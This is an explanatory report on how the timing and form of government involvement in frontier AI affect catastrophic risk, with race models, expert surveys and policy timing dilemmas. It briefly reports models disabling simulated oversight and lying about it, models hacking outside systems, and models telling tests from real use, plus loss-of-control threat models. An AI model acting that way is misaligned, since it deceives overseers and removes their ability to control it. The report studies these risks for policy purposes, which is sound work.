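# Government involvement in AI development: how its timing and form could lower or raise catastrophic risk

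## Government involvement in AI and the risks at stake

Private companies build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and governments are still working out what part to play. A government can test these companies' models, buy from them, take shares in them, require them to report on their work, order them to stop, or negotiate with other governments over what anyone may build. Some of these measures are meant to prevent a disaster, but those meant to increase national power or economic growth also change the odds of one. The debate is about which measures make a catastrophe less likely and when a government has to act for them to work.

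### What frontier developers do

A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds the most capable AI models of its time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese ones include Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Their models are general-purpose, so a single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

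The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes how developers make such a model. They collect an enormous amount of text, images and other data and feed it through a network of simple processing units. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. This stage, called pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, build it into a product, and release it.

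Two ingredients of this process matter for governments. One is compute: the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Compute is bulky and expensive, so a state has something physical to find, count or withhold. The other is the model weights, the numbers that record those connection strengths and make up the trained model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall an "open-weight" model after that. Others guard theirs, but it is uncertain how well this works. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights without government help. Distillation is a cheaper way to catch up than theft. A developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one,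 and some researchers have managed this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation alone cannot push the frontier forward, but it shortens the time a leader spends alone there.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of a lasting loss of human control over AI. People who worry about it have several different events in mind.

In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Some of this behaviour has appeared in laboratory experiments, where models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements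 about it. Experts disagree widely about the risk. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that the necessary capabilities will never arise or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time. The report judged the systems of its day too weak to pose this danger, but its evidence stops before December 2025, and the field changes quickly.

Misuse requires only a person with bad intentions and a capable enough model. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos only to selected companies and organisations responsible for critical software, because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities.

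AI could lead to war between states even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that shifts in the balance of power could trigger military escalation, and that a state might threaten or sabotage a rival that is nearing a decisive advantage. The last danger is that a few executives, officials or military officers use AI to seize power that nobody else can contest. They could do this through a private company or a government, which is one reason why handing AI to the state would not eliminate these risks.

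For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 how likely AI risks were to lead to catastrophe. The experts rated each risk over three rounds and could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. They considered one future in which governments and organisations carry on as before, and another in which both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. The table gives the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for four of the 24 risks.

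| Risk | Existing practice continues | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (through misuse, misalignment or accident) | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" here means roughly what most writers call a race, in which each developer or state gains from being first and so accepts more risk than it otherwise would.

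The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to institutions. This threshold is far lower than many writers have in mind. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. The study also deliberately left the second scenario vague. Each expert imagined a different package of policies, so the drop in the right-hand column shows that experts expect some action to help, but not which action or who would take it.

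### Forms of involvement, from shallow to deep

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats state control as a continuum. It runs from visibility into what developers are doing, to conditions on what they may release, to the integration of their work into defence and intelligence, and finally to seizure of a company. The nine forms below follow this sequence only roughly, since a strict export order can constrain a company more than a government shareholding does.

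1. Gathering information: the government makes developers tell it what they are building. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required them to give notice of any training run above 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and to share safety-test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
2. Standards and audits: an authority writes down good practice, and an auditor checks whether a company follows it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have signed the European Union's Code of Practice, a non-binding text under which they undertake to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.
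3. Release gates: a model must pass a government or third-party check before its release. China's filing and registration requirements for models work along these lines. The United States has a voluntary relative, an executive order of 2 June 2026 that asks developers for up to 30 days of early access.
4. Pace limits: a rule slows the growth of capability itself, as well as or instead of release. The clearest precedent comes from biology, where the US government in 2014 paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. For AI, 1,324 employees of AI companies called in July 2026 for the tools to do something similar, in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.
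5. Export controls: the state decides which foreigners may buy chips or use models. Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022.
6. Purchasing and subsidy: the state pays for AI, and gains influence and dependence together. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified government work, then clashed with the Pentagon in early 2026 over its refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.
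7. Part ownership: the state takes shares. The Trump administration did so with the chipmaker Intel. For AI companies the idea remains talk, though from unusual quarters: Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, found the president and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both open to it, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a 5% stake.
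8. A national project: a single state-led or state-owned effort replaces or absorbs the competing developers. The model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged a similar programme for AI that matches humans across the board.
9. Agreements between states: governments bind one another. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does this with the help of international inspectors, who supply the verification, that is, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to a limit. AI has so far produced mostly declarations, such as the one that governments issued at Bletchley Park in 2023.

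Several proposals combine these forms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation, two international bodies, and a US-led public-private project among allies. The project could eventually take over the largest training runs, which would improve information security and safety standards. The paper acknowledges one drawback, which is that the number of frontier projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one.

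### Why "more" or "less" is the wrong question

The nine forms of government involvement do not all push risk in the same direction, so they can't be ranked on a single scale from less risk to more. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group, describes two stories that have driven AI policy for years, and is sceptical of both. Both involve an active state, but with opposite policies. In one, AI may escape control, so governments should work together to slow it down. In the other, AI is a contest with China, so the government should help its own companies develop it faster.

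The same form of involvement can also lower or raise risk depending on when it is introduced. A release gate, for example, requires models to pass a test before release. If a government introduces one while models are fairly harmless, officials can gain practice at testing before much depends on the results, but the law may also lock in a test that later turns out to measure the wrong thing. A gate introduced late may miss the danger altogether, because a sufficiently capable model can do harm inside the company during training or internal use, before the gate applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early risk entrenching measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed.

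Two forms of government involvement can also undercut each other. The United States denies China advanced chips, partly on the ground that frontier AI is dangerous, but an international limit on AI would need China's cooperation. The Cairo Review argues that the stronger the American case that AI is dangerous, the more reason Beijing has to see each safety standard as a way to exclude China. Whether Beijing does see the standards this way would have to be checked against Chinese policy, but the tension exists even if both governments act in good faith.

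In a hypothetical case, three companies are each developing a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Alder will finish in month 12, Birch in month 13 and Cedar in month 15. Proper safeguards take three extra months. If only Alder adds them, it finishes in month 15, and Birch finishes first, without safeguards.

The government could subsidise Alder with chips that save it three months. Alder could spend that time on safeguards and still finish in month 12, ahead of Birch, or skip the safeguards and finish in month 9. If all three companies get the chips, their relative positions stay the same and the danger comes three months sooner.

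The government could instead set up an audit. Hiring auditors and writing the tests takes ten months, so the auditors would be ready before Alder finishes its model. But if the government has also paid the subsidy, Alder may finish a month before the auditors start. An audit can find that safeguards are missing, but it doesn't lower Alder's cost of adding them.

The remaining option is a common rule that binds every competing developer at once. If all three companies must do the safety work, they finish in months 15, 16 and 18, in the same order as before. They might promise one another to do this work without a rule, but *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, notes that an agreement among developers does not bind them. However, a foreign company that the rule doesn't cover and that is due to finish in month 14 would now finish first, without safeguards. And if the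 rule starts only in month 13, Alder's weights already exist and a thief can copy them. With other numbers, the three options would rank differently.

### Where things stand in December 2026

AI models can now find software vulnerabilities well enough that one developer has withheld a model from general release. Developers also do not fully control their models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Chinese developers are close enough to worry American ones, and on 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the world's largest open-weight model. Federal policy in the United States rests mainly on voluntary commitments. The order of 2 June disclaims any mandatory licensing, although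 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models from 12 June to 30 June. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have signed the White House Accord of 29 September, and on 3 December they accepted dates for carrying it out. Each is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). These pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The independence of the government's own experts is also in some doubt, because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's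 centre for AI standards to report informally to a White House office.

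## Why competing developers go faster than they would together

A company that keeps a costly voluntary pledge can lose its place to one that doesn't, as Alder would to Birch in the earlier example. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem with formal models, simplified games in which each developer does what is best for itself given what the others do. The models help identify which features of a race make developers go faster than they would if they decided together, and those are the features a government would have to change. The models can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because the researchers choose the numbers that go into them.

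### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

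Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range up to μ, so skill matters more when μ is higher. Full safety lowers a team's score by at most one point, so if μ is 10, skimping on safety helps a team very little.

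Suppose that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win, so its expected gain is s × e × ε/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and that win is now more likely to end in disaster, which gives an expected loss of ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(e × n). Safety therefore falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to cause a disaster by cutting its own safety.

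Armstrong and his co-authors worked out two further cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which everybody's capability is public. With maximum enmity, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
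| Their own only | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Knowledge does harm here because teams use it to judge when cutting corners will benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader drops precautions if the runner-up is close behind. With less enmity between teams, public knowledge can become safer than private knowledge.

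More teams generally mean more danger, but the middle row is an exception. When skill matters most and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case too unusual to justify splitting teams up, and recommended encouraging groups to merge.

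### What a month of delay is worth

In that model each team makes a single choice about safety, and time plays no part. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models developers who choose their speed. Its model covers the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers.

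Cutting research slows a lab down less than one might expect. Installed compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each stage, and quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the pace. A lab that halves its research share from 50% to 25% finishes the takeoff period after about 22 months instead of 18.

Gan's model represents the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. The risk accumulates, so a hazard of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. The hazard rises with the AI's capability and with the speed at which capability grows, and it falls as safety researchers learn more.

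Another month of delay therefore gives safety research more time before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also prolongs exposure to the models that already exist. Gan's value of a month, V, is the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard of the takeoff period. At racing speed, the extra knowledge lowers the hazard by about 10.8% and the longer exposure raises it by about 2.6%, so V is roughly 8.3%. V falls as labs slow down, because the first months of delay reduce the hazard most.

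The case for delay depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. Without that progress, V would be negative at every speed, and labs would have no reason to slow down even if they decided together.

### Why a racing lab turns the month down

If one of three equally advanced labs delayed for a month, it would be worse off in two ways.

The smaller one is the wait itself, because money that arrives later is worth less. Gan sets the discount rate, r, at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year.

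The larger cost of delay is a lower chance of winning the prize, the extra profit that goes to whichever lab ends up leading the market. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by a factor that depends on κ (kappa), the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates. At κ = 0.075, a month changes a lab's one-in-three chance of the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. Gan sets the prize at three times the value each surviving lab keeps whether it wins or not, so the prize's share of everything the labs together stand to gain, π, is one half. Losing 1.7 points then lowers the lab's expected earnings by 2.5%. Altogether, a month of delay lowers them by 2.75%.

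In return, the lab gets only part of the safety benefit. Its own research produces a third of the industry's hazard, so slowing down alone improves everyone's survival by V/3. The delay is worth it to the lab only if V/3 is at least 2.75%. In general, for N labs, a racing lab accepts the month if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With N = 3, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

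Under a common rule, all three labs delay together. The hazard falls by the whole of V, and nobody's chance of the prize changes, because the labs still arrive level. Waiting is the only cost left, so the labs would jointly accept the month if

V ≥ r

and r is 0.25%. The threshold for a lab on its own is 33 times as high. The three labs would each turn down a month that removed 5% of hazard, although all three would be better off if they all took it.

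The thresholds differ by 8 percentage points. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of these, and the other 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates.

### Racing and a common rule compared

A lab keeps slowing down until V drops to its threshold. Gan calculates where this happens in several situations:

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
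|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row nearly stops capability research for almost six years. A government seems unlikely to keep that up, so the fourth row may be a better guide to what a rule could achieve. A limit that delays the labs by no more than a year lowers the probability from 75% to 47%, a drop of 28 points, compared with 69 points under the full rule.

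One lab slowing down alone lowers the risk less than all three slowing down together. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same cut would achieve if it bound all three labs. If one lab cuts to 10%, the others settle at 46% and the probability is 68%, compared with 52% if all three cut to 10%. A joint promise without enforcement would not hold in the model either. At the slow pace, another month is worth only 0.25%, so each lab would gain by quietly speeding up again.

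Open publication would also lead to the slow pace. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier, and no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would also push the whole industry into danger at once, so the lab would have to count all of the hazard it added. Its threshold would drop to r, as under a common rule.

In practice, labs can gain a head start by publishing late, and they can keep some research back. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. It treats catastrophe as AI escaping its developers' control, so it doesn't account for people who would use published findings to make weapons. The result is therefore stronger as evidence about what drives a race than as an argument for publishing everything.

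### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% is an input to the model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses it as the upper end of a range. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, then chose κ to produce that result. The 8.3% threshold therefore doesn't measure how much real companies care about being first.

The results are less dramatic if the starting probability of catastrophe is 25%. The racing threshold is then 1.7% a month, about seven times the threshold under a common rule, and the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher gave a still lower estimate of 5 to 10%, though the surveys did not ask about an all-out sprint through a takeoff period. If the starting probability is below about 12%, impatience and the uncounted hazard would be enough to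 explain why labs would put half of their compute into research, even without the contest.

The extra danger comes partly from the contest and partly from labs ignoring the hazard they impose on others, and the share due to each depends on which cause is removed first. If speed no longer affects the prize, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If the contest continues but each lab must count all the hazard its own research creates, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% in the version that starts from 25%.

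Competing developers go faster because each counts only part of the hazard and each wants a better chance at the prize. These two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard. This is fairly good news for policy, because a government that could address only one of the causes would still remove much of the danger.

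Two simplifications are more questionable. Gan's joint optimum includes only the labs' own losses, so it leaves out everyone else's deaths and the benefits customers would miss during a delay. Each lab also picks one research share for the whole takeoff period and cannot react when a rival speeds up or slows down.

### Restraint without a rule

Companies react to one another, and this can change the outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment and can see each other's progress. A safety threshold rises steadily as researchers and institutions learn to handle more capable AI. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the leading firm is above the threshold.

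The firms can race, or they can "pace", which here means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises. Whether pacing is stable depends on the hazard of racing (λ), the speed at which safety improves as a fraction of the firms' top speed (g), the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit (α), and the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it (β):

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep up permanent pacing.
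- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and an endless race is not.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced. But a leader that paces while its rival races earns 0.3396 times its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going, because neither firm expects the other to stop. Between the two cut-offs, a government might need only to change what the firms expect of each other.

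This is more hopeful than Gan's finding that voluntary pledges collapse, because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other. A firm that breaks a pact sets off a race it would rather have avoided. In Gan's model, each lab commits permanently to one speed, so the others can't punish a lab that cheats. Real companies watch one another's releases closely, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. But their model has only two firms, and with five or six, a threat to resume racing is harder to direct at a single cheat.

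They find that profit-seeking firms have no reason to hold back while racing is fairly safe, even if the same race becomes dangerous later. Faster safety progress helps because firms then give up less growth by pacing themselves, but a race can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### More competitors

In most of these models, adding competitors makes a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches that conclusion with a model in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed.

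They also identify a critical number of firms, above which a firm's expected value from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, changes from positive to negative. Firms race even above that number. Dziuda's explanation, as reported by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This might explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from a similar puzzle about the governments of the United States and China.

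The effect of extra resources on the risk of disaster also depends on whether the number of competing firms exceeds the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the chance that AGI ends in disaster, but beyond the critical number, extra resources raise that chance. Restricting compute could therefore increase the risk in a market of two or three firms and reduce it in a crowded one.

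The exceptions to the rule about the number of competitors depend on particular assumptions. In Armstrong's model, extra teams can help if only weak teams take risks. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own compute rather than taking a share of a fixed stock. If each new lab also adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as their number grows. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because more labs could cause an accident.

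Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find a different exception by allowing firms to learn from each other's mistakes. Competition can still lead a firm to deploy AI too early, but a firm may also wait for its rivals to run the dangerous experiments, and then too few firms enter. A firm must survive a rival's failed experiment to learn from it, so this exception fits early accidents better than a lasting loss of control.

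The models also differ on whether one firm's caution slows its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to going slower can lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response to one lab slowing slightly depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times the value that each lab keeps regardless, and speed up if it is less. Nobody knows this ratio for the real industry, so a government that relies on one responsible company to slow the others is taking a risk.

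### Knowing how far along rivals are

The disagreement looks sharper on transparency. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another, while Fudenberg and Koh recommend revealing companies' internal progress before it becomes public.

Whether public knowledge of rivals' positions makes a race more dangerous depends partly on how decisive a small lead is. In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model by adding luck, so that the better team usually wins but not always. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn that they are close. The second effect is stronger if a small lead settles the race, which makes public knowledge more dangerous than private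 knowledge, while public knowledge is safer if luck plays a larger part.

In the case they plot, the switch happens where a lead of 0.1, on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44, raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. As in the original model, total ignorance is never riskier than private knowledge. But companies that publish test scores and hire each other's staff are unlikely to return to total ignorance.

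Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the two effects with history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets would soon have hundreds. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. In their reading, accurate information about such a wide gap would have slowed the race. Sputnik had the opposite effect. Its launch in October 1957 revealed that the contest was close, and President Eisenhower sped up an American programme that he had been content to let wait.

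The missile case is weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned the truth. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also raises doubt about whether those who are behind give up. In this laboratory experiment, participants who lagged behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants were also influenced by their opponent's earlier choices. Companies with boards and investors may behave differently from people in a game, but the result counts against relying on a wide gap to keep a race calm.

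The rest of the disagreement comes from how the developers use the information. Armstrong's teams make a single decision about safety after learning about their rivals, so they can use what they learn only to judge how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are trying to maintain a pattern of restraint, and each uses the information to check whether the other is keeping to it.

They test this by hiding each firm's progress for a fixed time, until it deploys the model. A firm that breaks the pact can then race unnoticed for that time and keep the lead it gains. In the middle range of hazard, where both racing and pacing can be stable, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. They suggest placing outside evaluators within companies to shorten it. Openness only protects restraint that already exists, so no amount of it produces restraint at low hazard, where firms have none.

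A government that announces how close the runner-up is may make the leader more reckless if the companies have not agreed on a limit. If they had, government inspectors could make the agreement workable by checking whether every company keeps to it.

### A test for government measures

In these models, developers go too fast because they gain something by arriving before their rivals and bear only part of the danger their speed creates. This suggests asking whether each form of state involvement reduces the reward for arriving first, makes developers bear more of the danger they create, or does neither.

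A rule on the pace of research that applies to all developers addresses both causes, because it keeps any of them from getting ahead and makes them decide about the whole hazard together. Other measures address only one cause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* discusses a promise by companies to give away a large part of any extreme profits from AI, which would leave the losers of the race less badly off. Legal liability could make companies bear more of the hazard, but only for accidents after which the company and the courts still exist.

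Many plausible measures would neither shrink the prize for winning nor limit developers' speed. Subsidising chips for Alder, Birch and Cedar alike, for instance, would leave the prize as large as before. On Gan's reading, the White House Accord of September 2026 also does neither, since it sets no limit on speed.

A measure that fails the test can still reduce risk. For example, better safety research reduces it directly. But in Gan's calculations, when safety research becomes more productive, racing labs respond to the lower danger by speeding up, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement.

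## What early and late mean

A rule on the pace of AI research could slow a race and still come at the wrong time. Opponents of regulation often call it premature and supporters call it overdue. The two sides can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about this, because they measure time in different ways. At least five measures are in use:

- Calendar date. In August 2026 the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates coding. A law that takes effect in 2028 could therefore come a year after that point or two years before it.
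- Capability level: what the best models can do, including models that companies use internally and have not released.
- Evidence of harm, which ranges from theoretical arguments and laboratory experiments to actual injuries.
- The state's readiness to act: its legal powers, trained staff and working tests.
- Entrenchment: how far investors, customers and other technologies depend on AI as companies build it now.

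For catastrophic risk, whether government intervention is early or late depends more on capability and evidence than on the date. Intervention is early if it comes before the dangerous capability, or clear evidence of its harm, exists, and late if it comes once the capability exists or is about to.

A single decision can be early by one measure and late by another. In Gan's scenario, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at racing speed. Suppose a government orders a pause in month 12. The pause is late by the calendar, since two thirds of the period has passed. It is early by capability, because progress speeds up so sharply towards the end that the models have made only about 30% of the period's capability gains. Almost nine tenths of the hazard still lies ahead. There is also an 85% chance that no catastrophe has happened yet, so officials may have little proof that the pause is necessary.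 The industry already has four times as much compute as at the start. If the government needs ten months to hire auditors and write tests, as in the earlier example of Alder, Birch and Cedar, it had to begin in month 2 to be ready for the pause.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, described the conflict between evidence and entrenchment in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. At first they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

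*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. Today anyone can see the damage, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them as well.

Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve the problem, so he looked for ways to keep technologies changeable. He favoured decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse. He also preferred systems made of many small units to a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has developed in the opposite direction, with a handful of developers and very large data centres, and releasing a model's weights is nearly impossible to reverse. More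 basically, his advice can help only with the smaller mistakes that come before a catastrophe, because nobody can learn from the catastrophe itself and correct it afterwards.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that a developer who can't predict anything won't know how much flexibility to pay for. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. But Croy answers that knowledge comes gradually. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars, so governments often have a period when they know something and can still act.

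How long that period lasts probably differs between AI risks. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies have managed risks better when they understood how the harm happens, even if the technology was new. They have done worse with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which describes general-purpose AI fairly well. The risk of a model helping someone make a known pathogen is closer to the first kind, since biologists already understand what the pathogen does, while loss of control is closer to the second.

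### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the AI form of this problem as an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute it partly to the best models improving noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and carry out. For example, some rules base how closely a model is supervised on the amount of compute used to train it. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by giving them more compute when they answer, which these rules do not count.

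In Collingridge's dilemma, a government that waits learns what is wrong, but by then the problem is expensive to fix. In the evidence dilemma, the harm may come before the government understands it, and the first conclusive evidence of a catastrophic risk could be the catastrophe itself.

Waiting also produces less evidence than one might hope. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. AI companies hold much of the evidence that does exist, including what data they trained on, what went wrong during development, and what their unreleased models can do. A government could obtain some of this by requiring disclosure, without restricting research. Several jurisdictions have started to do so through transparency and incident-reporting rules, but these are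 too new for anyone to know how useful they will be.

### When a month of delay is worth most

A government that can obtain only a limited delay has to decide at what capability level to use it. One simple method is to set a fixed cap on the share of compute that developers may spend on capability research. The AI Futures Project argues that most of the time gained this way comes at fairly low capability, where it is worth least, because haste is more dangerous later and later models are clever enough to help with safety research and governance.

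Gan's scenario supports the first half of this argument. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, when capability passes through the upper half of its range. A lab that halves its research share adds 4.1 months, but by Gan's formula for arrival dates, about 3.7 of those come before capability reaches the halfway point. The upper half, which is the most dangerous stretch, takes 3.3 months instead of 2.9.

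The extra early months are still useful if safety researchers learn something in them that protects people from later models. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the same scenario to a single lab and calculates the value of a month's pause at each date, assuming the lab then continues along its original path. The hazard comes from running the current model and from building a stronger one. A pause stops the building but leaves the current model running. At the start, this model is nearly harmless and almost all the hazard lies ahead, so a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8% of the total. The value then falls, and from month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

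The value of a pause also depends on what the lab does with its idle chips. If it moves its research compute into safety, the first month removes about 18% of the hazard, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, pausing remains worthwhile only until month 14.8.

Gan's result seems to contradict the AI Futures Project, but it depends on the assumptions that safety research is equally productive throughout the takeoff period and that lessons from weak models apply fully to strong ones. Gan relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which research compute goes to safety. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75% in every row.

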